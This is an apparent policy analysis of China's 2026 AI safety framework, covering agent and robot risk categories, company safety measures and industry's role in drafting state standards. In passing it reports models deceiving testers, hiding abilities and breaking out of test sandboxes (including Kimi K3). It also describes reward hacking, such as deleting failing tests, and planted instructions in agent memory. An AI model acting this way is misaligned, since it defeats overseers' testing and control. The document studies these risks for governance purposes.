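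The committee still separates the operational sense of loss of control from the escape sense, though less cleanly than its vocabulary suggests. The fifth principle uses *shikong* for misbehaving agents, while "breaking away from human control" appears among the derivative risks. The new entry on models falls between the two, because a model that obtains outside resources and deceives its testers is already doing some of what an AI would need to do to escape, even if it does so only to pass a test.

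This prominence has limits. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the introduction to its principles. In the same paragraph it promises to study shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, and the first principle calls for timely measures against risks to human survival. These passages do not specify when a developer should stop development. In an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that the framework calls for developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe these checks.

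China's binding rules on generative AI cover some of the same subjects. According to Zhao, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. A developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally has no such service to inspect, and much of the behaviour described in TC260's box happened during internal tests.

### Agents and robots

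TC260 now lists agents and embodied AI (robots and other AI systems with a physical body) as separate categories of application risk. The agent category has four entries: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, problems with the tools an agent calls, and corrupted or stolen memory. An office agent with too many permissions might read salary files it doesn't need. If an attacker plants a false instruction in its long-term memory, the agent might act on it weeks later.

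For embodied AI, the committee covers perception, physical action, contact with people and the behaviour of groups of machines. The entry on groups is the most distinctive. In an automated warehouse or a fleet of connected vehicles, one machine that loses control (单体失控, here in the operational sense) could set off a chain of accidents.

杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, explains the new categories. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says that people used to carry their behaviour from the physical world into the digital one, but now an agent's actions in digital space affect the physical world. He dates the change to late 2025, when large models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

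The framework's second appendix deals only with agents and takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese half. According to OhmyNews, its main demands are that organisations give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The Korean commentary compares this to managing staff from recruitment to departure.

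The last step addresses a weakness in the earlier frameworks, whose emergency controls would not stop an undetected copy of a program. Clearing leftover processes and cancelling credentials makes it harder for a retired agent to keep working unnoticed inside a company's network, but would do less to stop a copy on somebody else's server.

The comparison of agents to staff describes the controls well, but OhmyNews goes too far in also concluding that China has redefined the agent as a member of an organisation rather than a tool. TC260's introduction to application risks still calls AI a "technical tool" for raising productivity, and Xi had called it a trusted tool two months earlier.

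Companies had seen many of these demands before. In May 2026 the CAC and two ministries told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. A company that announces approval steps for its agents in late 2026 could therefore be following the May policy, the framework or an ordinary security manual.

As SESEC reported, TC260 introduced risk grading in Framework 2.0, and the three grading factors have not changed since, although OhmyNews counts the five risk levels among the additions of 2026. State media placed more emphasis in 2026 on matching each measure to the level of risk.

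The framework has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let a company try out a new product under agreed conditions, with some tolerance for mistakes. OhmyNews mentions entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. Companies probably like this part of the framework best. For example, a hospital and a developer could try a diagnostic agent on a limited number of patients without the full legal risk of an open launch.

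Some of the new material also bears on competition between Chinese and American firms. TC260 criticises both closed and open models in its entry on unreliable safeguards. It says that the developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. It also says that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The leading American companies sell closed models while many Chinese companies release open ones, so Chinese companies could use the criticism of closed models in their marketing. The criticism of open models fairly describes the concerns of critics of open release.

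Asked why companies would follow the non-binding framework, Wen says that regulators can measure companies against it and that a company that follows it voluntarily will earn more trust from customers. An executive could adopt the framework's procedures for either reason without agreeing with its warnings about self-improving AI.

### Beijing's answer to the American warnings

Several people in the American AI industry warned about AI in September. According to ETV Bharat, Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, said that people building advanced systems seriously believed AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress "should be slower".

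When reporters asked Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry about these warnings on 15 September, he said only that Beijing had "noted" the remarks. He then called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and referred to Framework 3.0, released the day before. He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own.

Much of the statement came from Xi's speech. Xi had called AI an invaluable asset that contains humanity's collective wisdom, and Guo called it "collective wisdom" and a "precious asset". Guo also spoke of AI "for the positive, for good", of inherent and secondary risks, and of a just and equitable system of governance. But Xi's passage on risk did not mention AI getting out of control. Guo may have taken that phrase from TC260's fifth principle or from the reporters' question. Either way, the statement is weak evidence that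 the ministry shared the Americans' fear of extinction.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, which he said would need China's cooperation. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that *China Daily* described the proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit".

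Analysts attribute the rejection to concerns about power rather than indifference to AI's risks. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies design. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium argues that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Her reading is consistent with the timing of TC260's strongest warning about self-improving AI, which the committee published two days after Amodei made his proposal. That was too soon for the warning to be a reply, and the committee did not soften its text after officials criticized the proposal.

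Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". They also differ over how to manage the risks. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the laboratories, whereas China relies on standards, security assessments and duties for developers.

Xi visited Washington later in September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence", with the next meeting by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xi again said that AI must stay under human control. Lee notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down, and that Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too.

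### What the companies said and did

By the end of September, a Chinese executive who wanted to talk about loss of control could cite many official statements. Xi, the regulator, the standards committee and the foreign ministry had all raised the subject within eleven weeks. The main political risk was now in supporting a slowdown, which state media had described as an American scheme.

The clearest report of what executives said is a Tsinghua CISS commentary written after July 2026. According to the commentary, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had both recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasised long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

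This looks like a change for DeepSeek, whose researcher at Wuzhen in November 2025 had said nothing about testing models for danger. The subject was not new for Tang, given Z.ai's promises in Seoul. AI laboratories everywhere also commonly use the terms "safety evaluation" and "responsible deployment", which sound more like the Seoul commitments than like Xi's four questions.

But these are the commentator's words, and the commentator was arguing that the United States and China are converging on AI safety, so had a reason to stress what the two sides share. The summary does not show whether Liang or Tang said "controllable", quoted Xi or talked about an AI escaping human control. It is also unclear whether they spoke before or after 17 July, and therefore whether their language followed the state's. The summary is not evidence about Alibaba, MiniMax, Baidu, Tencent, Moonshot AI, SenseTime,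 360 or iFlytek, whose leaders may have said a good deal in these months.

The companies' actions are easier to date, at least roughly.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened | Danger involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks | Misuse by hackers |
| August | Moonshot AI | Its Kimi K3 model got around a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute | A model evading its limits |
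| By 15 October | ByteDance | Set up a new safety department | Safety in general |
| By 15 October | DeepSeek | Worked on reducing reward hacking by agents | Misbehaving agents |
| By 29 October | Moonshot AI | Curbed Kimi's use for offensive cyber operations | Misuse by hackers |

Z.ai's decision to delay came four weeks after Xi's speech and a month before Framework 3.0. TC260 later observed in the framework that the developer of an open model cannot repair every copy after release, which is a good reason to strengthen the safeguards first. The delay was consistent with this point. Z.ai cannot have learned it from Framework 3.0, though earlier state texts had already discussed the risks of open models.

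Digi24 reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a secure test environment in August. Officials could describe the break-in at Hugging Face as an American failure, and in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. But TC260's box on models that break out of isolation applied to Chinese developers as much as to OpenAI.

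The October entries come from Concordia AI. Moonshot's limits on cyber offence came after both the incident and the framework, so the dates do not show which one led to them. The limits also do not address the problem found in the British test, because restricting what customers may ask for does not stop a model from leaving its sandbox.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to loss of control in the operational sense. Reward hacking means that a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The models in TC260's box that broke out of isolation to improve their results did a dangerous version of the same thing. However, engineers had studied reward hacking for years before any Chinese framework described it, and companies have commercial reasons to fix it.

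The companies' known measures deal more with misuse than with AI evading human control. Concordia AI similarly found, when it tested advanced models in early 2026, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

The foreign ministry, state media and foreign analysts rejected a slowdown, but none of them speaks for a Chinese developer. Z.ai's delay does not show support for one, because the company did not stop developing anything. Chinese companies have an obvious reason to dislike the idea. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes an industry already working around limits on computing power, and an agreed pause could preserve that industry's disadvantage. But a pause that bound only the leading American laboratories would give Chinese companies time to catch up, so they could welcome it while objecting to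 a general slowdown.

The pressure on the companies had grown by the end of the year. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote on 1 December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

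## How companies take part in drafting the state's documents

Some Chinese AI companies help to write the state's documents on AI risk. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to Framework 2.0, and six technology companies helped to draft a TC260 guide published for comment in January 2026. If these companies brought their own ideas into the drafting, a company that seems to repeat official language may sometimes be using language it contributed. Companies plausibly influenced passages on subjects such as cloud security, but no clause about AI escaping human control is known to come from a company's text.

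### Contributors to the three frameworks

TC260 probably consulted companies on Framework 1.0 in 2024. Geopolitechs writes that the committee gathered views from across the AI community so that the result would be practical and acceptable to industry. TC260's English text of the framework does not list the contributors.

Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements in Framework 2.0 name the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Framework 3.0 also has an acknowledgements page, in both Chinese and English. Xinhua's notice of the release names two of the bodies involved, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technical Support Centre, but mentions companies only as a group. OhmyNews reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies were involved,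 but not how many of them were companies.

| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who organised the drafting | TC260 | CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre | TC260 |
| Acknowledgements in the document | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies identified in the notice or commentary | None | Alibaba and Huawei, among others | None |
| Reported number of contributors | Not given | Not given | 26 |

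The coverage of Framework 3.0 does not show whether Alibaba and Huawei stayed or which companies joined. Only the acknowledgements page can confirm this. The official notice does not name Alibaba or Huawei, but that does not suggest they left, because the CAC's notice on Framework 2.0 did not name any companies either.

Companies receive different amounts of credit in official accounts. The notices for both later versions mention companies last, after specialist bodies and research institutes. Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, describes Framework 2.0 as the joint work of all three groups. Lin, writing for foreign readers, says the government drafted it in collaboration with "leading enterprises", which sounds more like a partnership. None of these accounts describes what any company did.

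Companies named in the acknowledgements can have contributed very different amounts. One company's engineer may have written a paragraph on data poisoning, while another company may have supplied a test method and a third may have sent a manager to a single meeting. TC260 also has its own reasons to include well-known companies, since listing them makes it look as though industry accepts the document.

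### From open call to published text

Companies' participation in TC260's work is best documented for the standards that follow a framework. TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard on grading AI risks, which SESEC calls *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Companies' opportunities to take part differ across the usual stages of developing a standard, and outsiders can see only some of what happens.

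| Stage | What TC260 does | What a company can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Invites organisations to take part | Offer staff and expertise | The invitation |
| Drafting group | Brings institutes and companies together | Propose wording or tests, or object to them | Usually only a list of names |
| Consultation draft | Publishes a text for comment | Send comments, even if it was not in the group | The draft |
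| Release | Issues the finished text | Adapt its products | The text, and any changes from the draft |

A company has the most influence when it leads a drafting group. China Mobile, a state-owned company, leads the group drafting the mandatory standard on AI agents. Outlook India quoted Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Some participants objected to binding rules, which suggests that members of such a group do more than approve a finished text.

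Companies could volunteer to work on the grading standard, but the drafting of the frameworks seems more closed. The official notices for Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 describe a state body "organising" institutes and companies, and mention neither an open call nor a consultation draft. A company that wanted to change a framework would therefore have needed an invitation.

### The January 2026 guide

TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI shows more clearly who takes part. It is a "practice guide", a technical document that the committee's secretariat issues to explain laws and standards, and it has less weight than a national standard. It covers the whole life of an AI application, from planning through deployment to retirement. The drafters name 22 organisations:

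| Type of organisation | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| State institutes and laboratories | 14 | The China Electronics Standardization Institute, CNCERT/CC, the CAC's data centre, and bodies for health, education, transport and other fields |
| State-owned banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Technology companies | 6 | Volcano Engine (ByteDance), Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant |

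The list ends with "and others" (等), so it may be incomplete. The six technology companies make up just over a quarter of the named organisations, and two of them, Alibaba Cloud and Ant, are affiliates. The drafters also name 51 individuals but not their employers, so the document doesn't show how many work for companies.

Many state bodies took part in drafting the guide, probably because it is written for organisations that use AI in hospitals, schools, banks or transport. The health, education and transport authorities sent people who know those fields. The technology companies took part mainly as suppliers.

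DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI are not among the named drafters, although these start-ups would have the most direct knowledge of training advanced models and are the closest to the problem of AI escaping human control. The whole explanation may be that large companies can more easily spare staff for committee work.

#### The clause on human control

The guide's last principle requires that humans have final control over AI and that AI applications not break away from human control (脱离人类控制). TC260 used the same Chinese phrase in Framework 3.0 eight months later. The framework may have taken the phrase from the guide, which companies helped draft.

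The guide's references make this unlikely. The guide refers readers to Framework 2.0 to identify risks, and uses the framework's definitions of "agent", "adversarial attack" and "data poisoning". Framework 2.0 had already called for humans to keep the final decision, and for one-click control in extreme situations. The guide similarly asks organisations to plan for "one-click takeover", a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. In this case the ideas came from the framework, and companies helped turn them into instructions.

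The phrase could also have reached Framework 3.0 without a company's involvement. The CAC's data centre worked on both documents, and its staff could have carried the wording over.

In a separate clause on machines that share a physical space with people, the guide uses *shikong* in the operational sense. The clause calls for a shut-off that people can easily work by hand, such as a red button on the side of a factory robot, so that they can stop a machine that is out of control.

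#### Passages where companies may have had a hand

Other passages closely match the drafters' businesses. For AI on a public cloud, the guide recommends encrypting data, isolating computing tasks and keeping audit logs. For very sensitive work, it suggests confidential computing, in which data stay inside protected hardware during processing. Three of the drafters, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Volcano Engine, sell cloud services and know these techniques well.

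The guide also says that user data on a phone or other device should in principle stay there, which is relevant to Huawei and Xiaomi as phone makers. It says that services capable of influencing public opinion need enough human monitors for their size, a duty familiar to Kuaishou, which runs a video platform. These matches show where companies had something to contribute, but they don't establish what the companies wrote, because specialists at the state institutes could have written all of this too.

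One requirement could favour large companies. The guide introduces an assessment that grades the maturity of organisations' AI safety work, and an application's developer and operator must each score at least as high as its risk grade. A hospital that wants a diagnostic tool in the fourth of the five risk grades would need a developer and an operator at the fourth level or above. If one fell short, it would have to improve or be replaced. Alibaba can afford the staff to pass such an assessment more easily than a company with thirty employees. But regulators have good reasons to want competent suppliers, so the advantage to large companies is weak evidence that those companies asked for the rule.

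However, a company is unlikely to have proposed the guide's clause on accidents for itself. Where AI could injure people, the guide encourages organisations to arrange unconditional relief in advance, so that victims of a serious accident get help before anyone settles who was at fault. The mild verb "encourage" (鼓励) might be a concession to companies, or just the normal language of a non-binding guide.

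The guide's rule on failed tests is stricter than anything the companies had promised on their own. If an application falls slightly short of its planned level of safety, the organisation should adjust the model and retest until it passes. If it falls far short, the organisation should redesign the application. ByteDance, Alibaba, Huawei and Ant had all signed the Safety Commitments of December 2024, which did not specify what to do with a model that missed its baseline. The guide included such a rule even though all four companies were in the drafting group. However, the organisation sets its own target, and the rule covers ordinary applications rather than the dangerous abilities of a new model.

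The January text is a consultation draft, so its wording and list of drafters could change. A final version would show whether clauses such as the one on accident relief were kept, but not who had wanted them changed, unless TC260 also published the comments it received.

### Proposals, meetings and white papers

Executives can also approach the state outside the standards system. Some sit in the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, its main political advisory body, and submit proposals at the annual sessions in March. The clearest case on AI safety is still Robin Li's 2019 call for ethics research, which probably did not cause the state principles that followed it. Executives may also propose something because they know officials favour it, so a proposal that comes before a state document did not necessarily influence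 it.

Meetings with leaders give companies better access but leave even less evidence of their influence. On 17 February 2025 Xi met heads of private companies in Beijing, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, to discuss the private economy as a whole. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April. Official accounts do not attribute any of the later language on AI risk to the founders. DeepSeek may have influenced the April session more through the success of its models than through anything Liang said at the meeting.

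Company researchers also meet academics and officials in more informal networks. *发起倡议* (2024), the founding appeal of the West Bund Dialogue in Shanghai, lists 29 bodies that wanted to work together on AI safety and governance. Eighteen are universities or parts of universities. Five are companies or company research institutes: Huawei and the institutes of Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile and SenseTime. The list also includes the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the China Internet Society and a district government. Two months before Framework 1.0 came out, the group announced that one of its aims was to help create safety frameworks or tools of public value.

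"Agile" governance, in which rules change quickly as the technology does, was already one of the state committee's eight principles in 2019. The appeal and Framework 1.0 both favour it, but the founders of the Dialogue were using an official term, so the term's appearance in the framework is no sign that they influenced TC260.

White papers are more promising sources because they are detailed enough for a close comparison. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) announces a study that China Telecom, Huawei, Ant, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several universities released during Cybersecurity Week in September 2025. They sorted the risks of agents by stage and proposed 33 safety measures. A year later, TC260 made agents a separate category of risk in Framework 3.0.

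| Stage in the white paper | Nearest entry in TC260's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the environment | Listed for robots, not for software agents |
| Planning and decisions | Faulty reasoning and planning |
| Learning and memory | Corrupted, distorted or stolen memory |
| Carrying out tasks | Problems with the tools and services an agent calls |
| No separate stage | Misuse of identity and permissions |

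Three of the four stages have a close counterpart among the agent risks. The dates fit, and Huawei and Ant are among the companies that help TC260 draft its texts. But Framework 2.0, released the same week as the white paper, already defined an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts, generally with memory, planning and tool use. Engineers generally divide agents into much the same parts, so the similarity could come from the state's earlier definition or from ordinary engineering practice.

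The white paper is also only partly a company text. A police ministry institute and two universities helped produce it, and a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor, Gu Dawu, was one of its chief editors. Even if TC260 had copied a sentence from it, that sentence might have come from Gu or the ministry.

### The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

State-backed laboratories share features of both companies and government bodies. They train models and publish research, as company laboratories do, but depend on public support. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the most relevant of them because it has written about AI escaping human control in more detail than most Chinese companies have.

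Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 risk framework, written with Concordia AI, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings below the "red lines" that a model must not cross. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. In the red zone they should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested models for dangers such as strategic deception, it found some in the yellow zone but none in the red.

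Suppose a test shows that a model can copy itself to another machine when an engineer asks it to. The model might then fall in the yellow zone, and the developer would restrict its access to outside servers before release. If the model could also evade efforts to shut down its copies, the developer would have to stop.

The laboratory's researchers had good access to the people who write state texts. One of the researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary on Framework 2.0 that the CAC published. The Shanghai AI Innovation Centre (上海人工智能创新中心), which is probably the laboratory under its registered name, helped draft the January 2026 guide. The laboratory also helped CAICT present the revised Safety Commitments. IT之家 reported that the revised text showed the determination of Chinese industry, although none of the four institutions that presented it was a company.

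Fourteen months after the laboratory published its framework, TC260 warned in Framework 3.0 of models that deceive testers and hide their abilities. The laboratory may have helped draw the committee's attention to this behaviour, but TC260 took its examples from industry reports, probably about American models. The most distinctive part of the laboratory's framework, a line beyond which work must stop, has no equivalent in the principles of Framework 3.0.

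### The search for a traceable clause

Convincing evidence that a state document took wording from a company would be an unusual phrase that appears first in the company's text and later in the state's, with no earlier source that both could have drawn on. None of the candidates meets this standard.

| Earlier text | Later state text | What they share | A more likely or equally likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
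| Gu and colleagues, mid-2024 | Framework 1.0 | A distinction between a system's own risks and those it makes possible | Existing classifications of risk |
| West Bund Dialogue, July 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Agile governance | The state committee's principles of 2019 |
| Alibaba's safety chapter, April 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Grading by risk | The Global AI Governance Initiative and European law |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Framework 3.0 | Models that deceive their testers | Reports from American companies |
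| Agent white paper, September 2025 | Framework 3.0 | Risks in planning, memory and execution | Framework 2.0 and common engineering practice |

Alibaba had the clearest opportunity to pass its ideas into the state's documents. It published its grading scheme with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, contributed to Framework 2.0 five months later, and then worked with the same institute on the January guide. The institute is listed first among the guide's drafters, a position that in Chinese standards usually belongs to the leader. Alibaba's scheme and the state's share an approach, but they grade risks by partly different factors and have no clause in common.

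A closer comparison might still find an unusual requirement that appears in both the white paper and Framework 3.0, such as a particular time limit for cancelling an agent's permissions. The white paper's 33 measures and the framework's appendix on agents are both detailed enough for such a requirement to stand out. If no earlier standard contained it, the case for company influence would be much stronger.

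### Whether scientists supplied the idea of escape

Another explanation is that scientists and policy advisers brought loss of control, in the sense of escape, into the frameworks. The order of publication supports this, since the scientists published their red lines six months before Framework 1.0. Neither Alibaba's paper with Tsinghua nor the main statements by Alibaba and DeepSeek in late 2025 clearly mentioned escape, so these companies are an unlikely source for the state's description of it.

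Scientists also had their own institutions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace the China AI Safety and Development Association to leading figures in the field and call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI. Sheehan and Singer read Framework 2.0 as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, though they say the coalition that produced it also included companies.

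Geopolitechs is more doubtful about academics' influence. It observed in September 2025 that they were debating AI governance intensely while the government had grown cautious, and that much of the debate seemed to have little effect on policy. This objection is serious for binding law but weaker for TC260's frameworks, where officials could easily let experts add a warning about self-replication because no company had to act on it.

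Framework 1.0 names no scientists either, so their part in the original clause is inferred from timing and wording. The clause also mentions self-awareness, which the scientists' red lines do not. By 2026 the drafters were relying on reports of real incidents, and a security engineer at CNCERT/CC could have understood those reports without attending any international dialogue.

Scientists and companies also overlap. Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the dialogues, had been president of Baidu. Alibaba's staff wrote their paper with academics at Tsinghua, and company researchers read the same journals as university researchers. At a TC260 meeting, a Huawei engineer could have argued for a warning about escape, and the published record would list only Huawei's name.

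The available evidence still suggests that the warnings about escape more likely came from scientists and advisers than from companies. Companies had more to contribute on securing cloud services, testing applications and limiting what agents can do, and the January guide shows them working on such rules.
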